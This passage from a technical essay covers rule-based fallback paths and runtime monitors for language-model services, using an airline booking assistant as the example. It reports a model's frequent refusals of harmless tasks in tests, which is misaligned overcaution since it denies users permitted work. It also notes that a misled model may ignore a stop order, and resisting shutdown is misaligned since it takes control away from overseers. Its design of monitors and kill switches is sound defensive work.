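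2. The code lists the passenger's trips with their cities and dates.
3. The passenger selects one and presses "cancel".
4. The code checks the three conditions and displays the reason if one fails.
5. The code displays the refund amount from the booking record and asks for confirmation.
6. The code cancels the trip, reads the record again to make sure, and puts the refund in the queue for staff.

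A passenger with two trips to Denver can select June 13 from a list, so the software doesn't have to interpret a written message. Menus on telephones and fixed commands on smart speakers also avoid free-form language. A fixed command is a pattern such as "turn on the [device]", and the program should reject anything that doesn't fit a pattern. Guessing what the user meant is risky, since the rule-based parser that Islam and Calheiros tested probably got about a third of its constraints wrong.

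### Sha's argument for a simple core

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the best-known argument for this kind of design in 2001. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on the paper, gives Sha's example of sorting a list. Sha runs quick sort, which is fast but hard to get right, and passes its output to bubble sort, which is slow but easy to verify. If the list is already in order, bubble sort finishes almost at once. If quick sort left items in the wrong order, bubble sort fixes them.

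A fallback path may be unable to repair damage done before it takes over. For example, bubble sort can't restore an item that quick sort lost, and a cancellation form can't undo a change that the model left half done before it failed.

Sha then models reliability, the probability *R* that a program runs for a time *t* without failing:

$$R=e^{-kCt/E}$$

Here *C* is the program's logical complexity, which grows with the number of cases that testing must cover, *E* is the development effort, and *k* is a constant. Doubling the complexity does as much harm as halving the effort. Budgets are finite, so effort spent on a second version leaves less for the first.

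Suppose *kt* = 0.1 and the total effort is 10. One complex version with *C* = 10 has a reliability of

$$e^{-0.1\times10/10}=e^{-0.1}=0.905$$

If three teams each write a complex version and the system takes a majority vote, each version gets a third of the effort. Its reliability *r* is *e*<sup>−0.3</sup> = 0.741, and the vote is right when at least two versions are:

$$r^3+3r^2(1-r)=0.833$$

The third option puts an effort of 8 into the complex version and 2 into a simple core with *C* = 1, which performs only the critical function. Their reliabilities are *e*<sup>−0.125</sup> = 0.882 and *e*<sup>−0.05</sup> = 0.951. The critical function fails only if both do:

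$$1-(1-0.882)(1-0.951)=0.994$$

The same formula gives two more comparisons.

| How the effort of 10 is spent | Critical function works | Full service works |
|---|---|---|
| One complex version | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Three complex versions with a majority vote | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Two complex versions, the second taking over from the first | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Complex version (8) and simple core (2) | 0.994 | 0.882 |
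| Simple core alone (10) | 0.990 | Never |

The simple core alone does nearly as well as the combination, so most of the gain comes from simplicity rather than from having two paths. The airline keeps the complex version because its passengers want the full service. The complex version's reliability drops slightly, from 0.905 to 0.882, because some of the effort went into the core.

These results assume that the versions fail independently and that the system always switches to the core when it should. According to Foo, Sha acknowledges that neither is easy to achieve. If the switch misses one failure in ten, 0.994 falls to 0.983.

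The ranking depends less on independence. In the worst case, the core fails only when the complex version has failed too, so the critical function is as reliable as the core, at 0.951, which is still better than one complex version. Three voting versions that always fail together are only as reliable as one of them, at 0.741.

The assumption about budgets is weaker than it was in 2001. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program. If each of the three voting versions could have the full effort of 10, the reliability of the vote would reach 0.975. That is higher than the simple-core design's reliability for full service, but not for the critical function.

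Nobody has measured *k* or *C* for a booking system or a language model, so the formula is useful for comparing designs but not for predicting failure rates. It does support keeping an old form, since Sha counts a reused component as adding no complexity because someone has already verified it.

### Whether separately written programs fail separately

Even if the ranking holds, the size of the benefit depends on how often both paths fail on the same request. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether failures in separately written programs are statistically independent.

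Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the results with a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the other 21 each succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs.

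But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson compared this count, *K*, with the number *μ* that independent failures would produce:

$$z=\frac{K-\mu}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu/n)}}$$

where *n* is the million inputs. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their 99% level, and they got 100.51. That implies a *μ* of about 126, so joint failures were roughly ten times as common as independence predicts. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

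Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities.

Critics objected that students aren't professional developers. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes the dispute and concludes that later experiments and theory support the result. If some inputs are harder than others, people working separately will tend to fail on the hard ones. He also says this test may be close to a worst case because the program combines many conditions with "or", which hides errors most of the time and then exposes them in several versions at once.

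In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be 115. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the language or the tool often made no difference, and 81 pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

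Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful. These averages depend heavily on one very bad program, though, which caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures per million. Voting protects well against one bad program but hardly at all against a mistake that most programs share.

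The airline would therefore gain less than it might expect from having a second team, or a second coding agent, rewrite its full booking logic. Bishop suggests that backups that do the job differently may be a better use of the money, because they also protect against errors in the specification. The form differs in its input, since it has no free text to misread, but it applies the same 24-hour rule as the plan checker. If the policy doesn't specify whether the 24 hours start at payment or at confirmation, both paths may be wrong about the same bookings.

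Writing the 24-hour rule separately for each path probably wouldn't help much. Two programmers could easily get the same awkward case wrong, such as a booking made on the night the clocks change, and the two versions might stop matching the next time the policy changes. One small, well-tested function that both paths use seems better.

### Hidden dependencies

Sharing whole services is much harder to justify. If both paths need a login service that works 98% of the time, the 0.994 in Sha's example falls to 0.974, and a better form cannot make up the loss. Some of these dependencies are hard to notice because they cause no problems until the model stops working.

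| Hidden dependency | Why the form stops working | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A model decides which path gets each request | Requests never reach the rules | Give the form its own web address |
| The booking search matches by meaning | Each search calls a model, even if the index is intact | Look up the exact booking number |
| A model scores each login for fraud risk | Nobody can log in | Use a password and a code sent by ordinary software, with lower limits |
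| A cloud model turns speech into text | The rules receive no text | Offer keypad menus or a small local recogniser |
| Only the model fills in a required field | The database rejects the form's changes | Let the passenger choose from a fixed list |
| The link to the form appears only in the chat window | Passengers can't find the form | Put a permanent link on the home page |

Removing one of these can weaken security or convenience. Without the fraud score, for instance, the airline might let people cancel trips but not change the email address on an account.

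Home Assistant, the household system that tries its own rules before a language model, has had trouble with the first dependency in the table. Its developers noticed that many easy commands were still going to the model. Home Assistant's *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025) describes their solution, a setting called "prefer handling commands locally".

Even with that setting on, the rules don't always get the request. In the forum post *Having trouble setting timers vie Voice PE recently*, one user's log from June 2026 shows the setting on and the request correctly transcribed as "Set the timer for six minutes." The rules didn't process it, and a language model replied that it couldn't set timers. Another post, *“Prefer handling commands locally” during continued conversation*, reports that the system doesn't try the rules once a conversation with the model has started, so a command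 could work at first and fail a minute later. These are individual reports, and the problems may not affect everyone, but developers can easily check for them.

Voice control also depends on speech recognition. Matching a command against a list needs no model, but turning speech into text usually does. Home Assistant therefore released Speech-to-Phrase, which recognises only a fixed set of phrases and works without an internet connection. It takes less than a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer. It can't add "rice" to a shopping list, because the item could be any word, but that limit is acceptable for a fallback path that can still switch lights and set timers.

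Rules also change how the assistant sounds. Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI* warns that rule-based replies won't have the personality the user gave the AI. It suggests turning the local option off if the assistant must never break character.

### When voice assistants moved to language models

Amazon and Google went further than Home Assistant and replaced their older assistants. According to Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president responsible for Alexa, the old version used rules that engineers programmed one feature at a time. The new one, Alexa+, combines more than 70 AI models, and an orchestration system sends each request to one of them.

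*Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (The Star, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times) found Alexa+ worse than the old Alexa at some basic tasks. Alexa+ ignored a request to cancel an alarm, which the old version had handled hundreds of times. Rausch recalled an early internal demonstration in which Alexa+ took more than 30 seconds to play a song. Fortune (2025) reported that Alexa+ said Spotify was playing when it wasn't, although the reviewer may have missed a setting.

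The change had benefits. Consumer Reports found that Alexa+ understood "turn on the light over the sink" without the light's exact name and turned on the fan after a remark about a damp bathroom. A fixed list of commands would miss both unless somebody had added those phrases.

Google had similar trouble with Gemini for Home, its replacement for Google Assistant. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* on November 12 that turning off lights and setting timers had become recurring problems. Later that month, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* that Google had finished rolling out faster handling of common commands. Steele (2026) found people in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* who had resisted the change but now liked Gemini's speed.

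This evidence comes from reviews and users' posts, and nobody seems to have published failure rates for the old and new assistants on the same commands. Still, many of the complaints concerned tasks that rules had done well for years, which favours trying rules first. As the models improve, trying rules first will help less, and the reason to keep the rules will increasingly be to handle commands during model outages.

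The reviewer in The Star solved his problem by going back to the old Alexa. Fewer people can do that now. Forkast reports that Amazon has replaced standard Alexa on every supported Echo device in the United States. Google will end Assistant on speakers and displays in August 2027, according to *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026). A company that retires its rules this way loses a fallback path it had already paid for.

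### Two systems that can continue without the model

*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) describes a system for restoring electricity after a network failure. Ordinary code lists the possible actions, such as repairing a line or reconnecting a group of customers. Language-model agents combine these actions into several plans and choose one. A simulator tests every plan, and the system carries out only the first action of the chosen plan before planning again.

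The fallback takes over if a model doesn't answer, returns badly formatted output, or picks an action or plan that isn't on the list. Code then builds plans from the same list and chooses the plan *p* with the highest score:

$$S(p)=\lambda_1L(p)+\lambda_2N(p)-\lambda_3V(p)-\lambda_4I(p)$$

*L* is the restored demand, weighted by priority, and *N* is the number of critical customers reconnected. *V* and *I* measure violations of voltage and line-load limits. The operator chooses the four weights, the λs.

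Suppose plan A reconnects a hospital and has a weighted demand of 2, plan B reconnects no critical customers and has a weighted demand of 3, and neither breaks a limit. With λ<sub>1</sub> = 1 and λ<sub>2</sub> = 2, plan A scores higher, 4 to 3. With λ<sub>2</sub> = 0.5, plan B scores higher, 3 to 2.5, even though it leaves the hospital disconnected. Somebody has to choose the weights before the emergency, and Chowdhury and Li don't publish recommended ones. A low λ<sub>3</sub> could also let a plan win despite a voltage violation, but a separate check cancels any action that breaks a limit.

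The fallback for badly formatted output remains largely untested. It never ran in the tests on the largest network, because the models always formatted their output correctly. It also wouldn't run if a model chose a poor plan in the correct format.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a path without a language model could do well here. Chowdhury and Li compared their system with a conventional search that simulates many sequences of actions and uses no language model. The search restored 94% to 97% as much weighted demand as their system in five of six settings, and 76% as much in the other. An operator could reasonably use such a search as the fallback if it ran fast enough.

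Oliveira's word game has a simpler fallback. If the model can't write hints, the game uses three templates: people know the thing, it turns up in everyday life, and it has a certain number of letters. These hints are nearly useless, but the player can still guess the word from the coloured letters, which is the essential part of the game. A script checks the word lists for duplicates and encoding errors. Earlier, when the model chose the words, 10% to 15% of them broke the rules even after several rounds of better instructions.

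Oliveira says the game remains fully playable even if the model never responds successfully. But the published code may have a hidden dependency, because the function that prepares new puzzles stops with an error if the model's engine isn't ready. An engine that never loads could therefore cause more trouble than one that writes bad hints, unless another part of the app handles that case.

### Deterministic rules can still cause disasters

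A rule-based path can also do great harm. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. MCAS contained no AI, and its response to a given reading was predictable. But it relied on one sensor at a time, even though the aircraft had two. False readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

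The airline's forms could fail in the same way as MCAS, although MCAS wasn't a fallback path. Suppose the form for same-day changes automatically moves passengers off any flight that the status feed lists as cancelled. If the feed is wrong, the form could move everyone off a flight that is about to leave, faster than any staff member could, and every test of the form's logic would still pass.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings, and MCAS doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS also acts only once each time the readings indicate a stall. The airline can similarly compare the status feed with the gate's records, and stop automatic changes after the first 20 passengers until a person has checked them.

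Comparing two sources doesn't show which one is wrong, so the designer also has to decide what the system does when they disagree. For MCAS, doing nothing is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The choice is harder for the town's pump. If one level switch indicates an empty tank and another a full one, running the pump may cause a flood and stopping it may leave the town without water. Stopping it and sounding an alarm is probably better, but a repair crew would then have at most eight hours before the water runs out, and much less if the tank is nearly empty.

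## Switching to the rules and back

The system needs to switch to its fallback path early enough to prevent damage, but not so readily that passengers lose the language model's better service unnecessarily. Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for aircraft and robots, and some of their methods also suit a booking assistant.

### Switching while the system can still recover

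The Simplex architecture applies Sha's idea of a simple core. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but has not been proved safe, with a baseline controller, which does less but has been verified. A monitor checks what the advanced controller proposes and switches to the baseline controller before the system becomes unsafe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used this design to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running.

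Runtime assurance is the general name for keeping an unverified component within safe limits in this way. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. This would help an airline that replaces its model every few months.

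The monitor has to act before something goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore needs the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the baseline controller can still keep the system safe.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this set formally. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the system is in state *s* and takes action *a*. Let *β*(*s*) be the baseline controller's action in state *s*, and *U* the set of harmful states. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set for which

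$$s\in R\;\Rightarrow\;f(s,\beta(s))\in R\qquad\text{and}\qquad R\cap U=\varnothing$$

In words, the baseline controller can keep the system inside *R* forever, and nothing in *R* is harmful. If the advanced controller proposes action *a*, the monitor must switch whenever

$$f(s,a)\notin R$$

Phan and colleagues illustrate this with a rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration *b*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. If the nearest obstacle is at distance *d*, the state is recoverable when

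$$\frac{v^2}{2b}<d$$

For example, let *b* be 5 m/s². The rover is 12 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, and the advanced controller keeps proposing to accelerate at 3 m/s². The monitor checks every tenth of a second.

| State | Speed | Distance to wall | Braking distance | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10.0 m/s | 12.00 m | 10.00 m | 2.00 m |
| After one step of acceleration | 10.3 m/s | 10.99 m | 10.61 m | 0.38 m |
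| After two steps | 10.6 m/s | 9.94 m | 11.24 m | None: 1.30 m too short |

The monitor allows one step of acceleration, then blocks the next and brakes, and the rover stops 38 cm from the wall. If the monitor checked only the rover's present state, and not the state the proposed action leads to, it would brake one step later and the rover would hit the wall at 3.6 m/s.

The guarantee depends on knowing how well the rover brakes. On a wet floor that reduces *b* to 4 m/s², the braking distance from 10.3 m/s is 13.3 metres, and the rover crashes even though the monitor worked as designed. Designers can assume the weakest braking they expect, but the monitor will then switch earlier on dry floors too.

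### Switching back without getting stuck

In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in control forever after a switch, as Phan and colleagues note. This is fine for an emergency stop, but not for an airline whose model was down for ten minutes. Their version, Neural Simplex, adds a condition for switching back. The monitor simulates the advanced controller over the next *T* steps and returns control at time *t* only if no action would cause another switch:

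$$f(s_k,a_k)\in R\qquad\text{for every }k=t,\dots,t+T$$

A simpler version waits until the system is a set distance inside the boundary of *R*.

Without a condition like this, the two controllers can alternate rapidly. Once the rover has stopped 38 cm from the wall, its state is recoverable again. If the advanced controller gets control back at once, it accelerates for three steps before the monitor brakes, and the rover creeps towards the wall in short jerks. If the monitor first looks one second ahead, it predicts the next switch and keeps the rover still.

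A rule-based fallback can keep a rover safe but leave it stuck. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, drawing on their work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They had designed a verified fallback controller to prevent collisions, and recognised that a fallback and a primary controller can interfere with each other and impede progress towards the goal. They don't report how often this happens. They responded by trying to verify the neural network itself, but they worked with small networks, and nobody can do the same for a large language model.

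The airline's two paths could also interfere with each other. The assistant might hold a seat on a new flight, and the form might treat the held seat as an abandoned change and release it. The passenger then returns to the assistant, which holds the seat again. A simple remedy is to count the switches for each booking and send the passenger to staff after the second switch.

Neural Simplex also retrains the neural network while the baseline controller is in charge. The network runs in "shadow mode", proposing actions that the rover doesn't carry out, and the training penalises unrecoverable ones. An airline that rents its model usually can't retrain it like this, but it can use shadow mode to check whether the model is working again.

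### Storing a checked plan instead of verifying a controller

A verified baseline controller is often hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for one by having the monitor always keep a checked escape plan.

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller writes a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and should end in a condition the system can stay in, such as parked at the roadside.
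3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If it is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and runs its first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor runs the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

The proof is a short induction. The system starts with a safe stored sequence, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe sequence, so there is always a safe one to follow. This holds however badly the two controllers perform, as long as the monitor is correct and its model of the system is accurate. A monitor that rejected every new sequence would also keep the system safe, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second theorem. If the advanced controller's commands are always recoverable and the other controller and the monitor work perfectly, the advanced controller never loses control.

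In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle. The aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart even though the neural networks steering them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The researchers acknowledge that the design needs a more complex monitor, which has to check each sequence quickly.

### Auto GCAS: runtime assurance in service

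The best field evidence for this kind of switching comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. The unverified controller is the pilot, who may faint in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up, and the fallback is a single manoeuvre.

The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the autopilot takes over. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) describes the manoeuvre as an abrupt roll to upright and a pull of about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The pilot can end it at any time.

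In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The developers of the collision-avoidance system worked hard to limit needless interventions. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs et al. say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

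In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when they would consider an intervention needless. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. An aircraft at 400 knots covers about 300 metres in that time. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying, and the system doesn't act during landings or refuelling. Unlike the original MCAS, it also doesn't act when a component it relies on has failed.

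The official count is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in *Auto GCAS*. The head of its Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Before the system entered service, Fabara reported a forecast that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the rest of the fleet's life, so it has already saved more people than its developers expected.

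These counts of successes leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent and needless pull-ups, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. According to the Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If service conditions resemble the tests, the manoeuvre probably fails less than 0.2% of the time once it starts. The evidence for switching to a simple, familiar fallback at the last moment is therefore strong, at least where engineers can calculate that moment.

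### What carries over to language-model agents

Engineers know how an F-16 flies and where the mountains are, but they have no comparable model for calculating when a booking assistant must switch to its rules. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make this point about shielding, a related method that corrects unsafe actions, in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper published in May. Shielding needs a known model of how actions affect safety, and they argue that the environments of language-model agents don't provide one.

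In one way, software is easier to stop than a rover, because it has no momentum. If the airline's assistant stops after looking up a booking, nothing bad happens. The danger comes mostly from a few steps that are hard to reverse, and developers can go through these by hand if the agent has a short list of actions.

| Step | How ordinary code can undo it | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a seat | Release it | Any time |
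| Cancel a booking | Restore it | Until the seat goes back on sale, an hour later |
| Queue a refund | Remove it from the queue | Until staff send the money |
| Email the passenger | Send a correction | Too late once the passenger has acted on it |

A state of the booking system is recoverable if ordinary code already has a checked list of steps that leads from it to an acceptable end. Black-Box Simplex is similar in that it also relies on a stored plan instead of an equation. The executor should refuse any step that would leave the system without such a list, unless the step is deliberately final.

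An undo list can't always restore the earlier state, because other people change the same records. If the assistant gives up a passenger's old seat before securing a new one, another customer may buy the old seat a second later, and the undo list can't get it back. The safe order is to secure the new seat first. A programming agent that can run any command is much harder to cover with an undo list, and its owner may have to rely on restoring a saved copy of the whole machine.

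Bensalem and colleagues recommend separate checks at three stages. Before the agent observes anything, the system checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules. It then checks whether it is approved for the current conditions, and finally monitors the actions as they happen. If conditions are unsuitable, the system restricts the plan or a person takes over. In their example, a care-home robot has to visit three rooms, but one is closed for a medical procedure. The system blocks that visit and allows the other two. Similarly, the airline could block same-day changes but still allow cancellations when its flight-status feed doesn't match the gate's records.

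They also suggest limiting how far an agent can go before a checkpoint, and lowering that limit when conditions get worse. This is easy to apply to software, since the executor can stop after a set number of steps.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose a Simplex-style layer for machines that use language models and similar systems. It keeps a verified controller on standby, and the monitor's thresholds are set by testing. They also want each learned component to report "unknown" when it is too uncertain, so that the rest of the system doesn't treat a guess as a fact. They write about vehicles and robots. Their advice on thresholds applies just as well to a booking assistant, but the verified controller is harder to replicate there, because a cancellation form can do only some of the assistant's work.

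### Usable triggers

Without an equation for the recoverable set, the airline has to switch on signs of trouble that ordinary code or a person can detect.

| Trigger | Example for the airline | What to switch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No plan after 20 seconds | That request | Fast but wrong plans |
| Invalid output | Three plans in a row don't fit the schema | That request | Well-formed but wrong plans |
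| Rule violation | The checker rejects the last permitted attempt | That request | Wrong plans that the rules allow |
| Abnormal rate of refusals or errors | 12 refusals in 400 requests, when four is normal | All requests | Small or gradual changes |
| Operator's order | Staff discover a fault | One function, or everything | Faults nobody has noticed |

Timeouts are the simplest trigger for switching to the rules and should come first. Mehmood and colleagues recommend one even for their proven design, because a controller can enter an endless loop and never produce a command. The time limit must leave the passenger enough time to use the form. Twenty seconds is fine for cancellations if the 24-hour limit counts from the original request.

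Choosing a threshold for refusals requires estimating how often chance alone would cause a false alarm. Suppose the model normally refuses 1% of requests, and the monitor counts refusals in batches of 400 requests, with 25 batches a day. The average is four refusals per batch, but some batches will have many more. If refusals are independent, a threshold of 10 gives a false alarm about every five days, and a threshold of 12 gives one about every six weeks.

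With the threshold at 12, the monitor detects a jump to 5% in the first batch about 98% of the time. It detects a rise to 2% in only 11% of batches, so detection would typically take nine batches, or about nine hours. Large jumps are plausible, given how often Claude Fable 5 refused harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. A small rise may be tolerable for a day, since passengers whose requests are refused can still use the form.

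### What false alarms cost

Some monitors flag individual plans that look bad, for example by comparing a plan's dates with those in the passenger's message. Bad plans are rare, so most alarms will be false, even from a good monitor.

Say that 0.5% of the airline's 10,000 daily requests lead to bad plans, which is 50 a day. The monitor detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of the good plans. It then catches 45 bad plans, misses 5, and raises 199 false alarms on the 9,950 good ones. That makes 244 switches to the rules, of which 199 are needless. In general, if *p* is the share of bad plans, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is justified is

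$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pD}{pD+(1-p)F}=\frac{0.0045}{0.0045+0.0199}\approx0.18$$

| Detection | False alarms | Switches a day | Needless | Bad plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 244 | 199 | 5 |
| 99% | 2% | About 249 | 199 | About 1 every two days |
| 90% | 0.2% | About 65 | About 20 | 5 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate removes most switches, while improving detection barely changes their number. This is one reason the developers of Auto GCAS concentrated on preventing needless interventions.

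A monitor whose alarms are false four times out of five can still be worth having. If the alarms fall evenly across all requests, the forms can handle 60% of the 244 flagged requests and staff get the other 98, which take 9.8 hours at six minutes each. That is about 13 minutes of staff time for each bad plan caught. Sorting out a cancelled holiday takes much longer than that, although fixing a wrong seat assignment may not.

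An alarm about one plan should switch only that request to the forms, and the whole airline should switch only when there is evidence of a general fault. At 244 alarms a day, one occurs every six minutes on average. If each alarm moved the whole airline to the forms for 15 minutes, the model would hardly ever be in use.

The airline also can't predict from theory how many bad plans the monitor will miss, so it has to test the monitor on plans already known to be bad. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* derives a limit for a monitor that estimates the probability that each case is critical and raises an alarm above a threshold *θ*. If the probabilities are never off by more than *ε*, missed critical cases make up at most *θ* + *ε* of all cases. With *θ* at 2% and *ε* at 1%, the limit is 3%. But only 0.5% of the airline's plans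 are bad, so a monitor that missed every one of them would still be within the limit.

### Turning the model off by order

Automatic triggers can't detect a fault that looks like normal service. Suppose a new version of the model reads "next Friday" as this Friday. Its plans arrive on time, fit the schema and break no rule. The airline learns about the fault from complaints, and somebody then has to turn the model off manually, even though the automatic checks show no problem.

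One person on each shift needs to have been given the authority to order the switch without waiting for a meeting. The control should be ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model or its supplier. A stored setting that the executor reads before every step is enough, as long as the executor also stops if it can't read the setting. Staff should also cancel any passwords that let the model's software reach the booking system by another route. Telling the model to stop isn't a reliable substitute, because a misled model may ignore the instruction.

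The airline should be able to give the order for one function at a time. If the fault affects only dates, the airline can turn the model off for flight changes and keep it for questions about baggage. The order should also block failover to another version of the same model until somebody has tested that version, because it may have the same fault.

How fast the order takes effect matters less for an occasional mistake than for an attack. At 40 wrong plans a day, a fault that staff take three days to discover has already affected 120 passengers, and another half hour adds about one more. But if hostile text is reaching hundreds of passengers' conversations in an hour, switching a few minutes sooner can save thousands of dollars. In both cases the airline also needs a list of the bookings changed since the fault began, so that staff can repair them.

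### Handing over in the middle of a plan

A switch can come when a job is half done. For example, a passenger moves to a Friday flight that costs $80 more, and the plan has four steps:

1. Hold a seat on the new flight.
2. Charge the $80.
3. Change the booking to the new flight.
4. Email the new itinerary.

The model's supplier has an outage just after step 2. If the executor is ordinary code working through an accepted plan, it can finish the plan, because it no longer needs the model. The handover is harder if a model chooses each next step. It is also harder if the airline turned the model off because its plans were suspect, since the plan in progress might be wrong too.

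The fallback path first needs a record of how far the plan got. The executor should therefore write each step to permanent storage before starting it, and the result afterwards. If the system crashes during the charge in step 2, the record shows that the charge started but not whether it succeeded.

The remedy is to make steps safe to repeat. The executor gives the charge a unique number, and the payment service ignores any repeat with that number, so the fallback path can resend the charge without taking another $80. "Set the flight to Friday's" is also safe to repeat, but "move the flight one day later" isn't, because each repeat would move it another day.

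Each step also needs an undo step, prepared before the original step runs. If the plan is suspect, code works backwards through the record, refunding the $80 and then releasing the seat. An undo step can fail, so it must also be safe to repeat, and staff should take over if it keeps failing. The email comes last in the plan because it can't be recalled.

A slow model may return its answer after the handover. If the answer is 30 seconds late, the passenger may already have used the form to choose a Saturday flight. To prevent a conflict, the system can keep a counter for each booking and increase it at every handover. The model's late plan has the old number, so the executor rejects it.

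Switching back to the model needs a delay. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if the fallback stays in control until a separate release condition holds, such as a fixed time passing or a person returning control. Setting different thresholds for switching to the rules and returning to the model helps, but it may not be enough. If the system switches at 12 refusals in the last 400 requests and returns when the count falls to four, eight more refusals can trigger another switch. At the airline's average traffic, that could happen in just over a minute.

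The airline could instead keep everyone on the forms for at least 30 minutes while the model writes plans in shadow mode. If the plans pass the checks, it can send the model 5% of new requests, then the rest. Each half hour of waiting leaves about 83 free-text requests to staff or a queue, so a much longer delay after a brief outage would add a lot of work for staff or lengthen the queue. After an operator's order, though, the model should stay off until a person confirms that the fault is fixed. Passengers partway through a form should finish it.

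## Calculating how much availability it adds

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages at the same time. An airline that planned to fail over from one to another might have found both down. The value of a rule-based path depends on how often models go down together and how many requests the rules can handle when they do.

### Three suppliers down on one morning

The first reports gave no cause. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collects the companies' later explanations.

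| Service | Period of errors (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | An unspecified "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 to about 17:00 | An outage at SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

Anthropic closed its incident at 16:23, seven minutes after the errors ended, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

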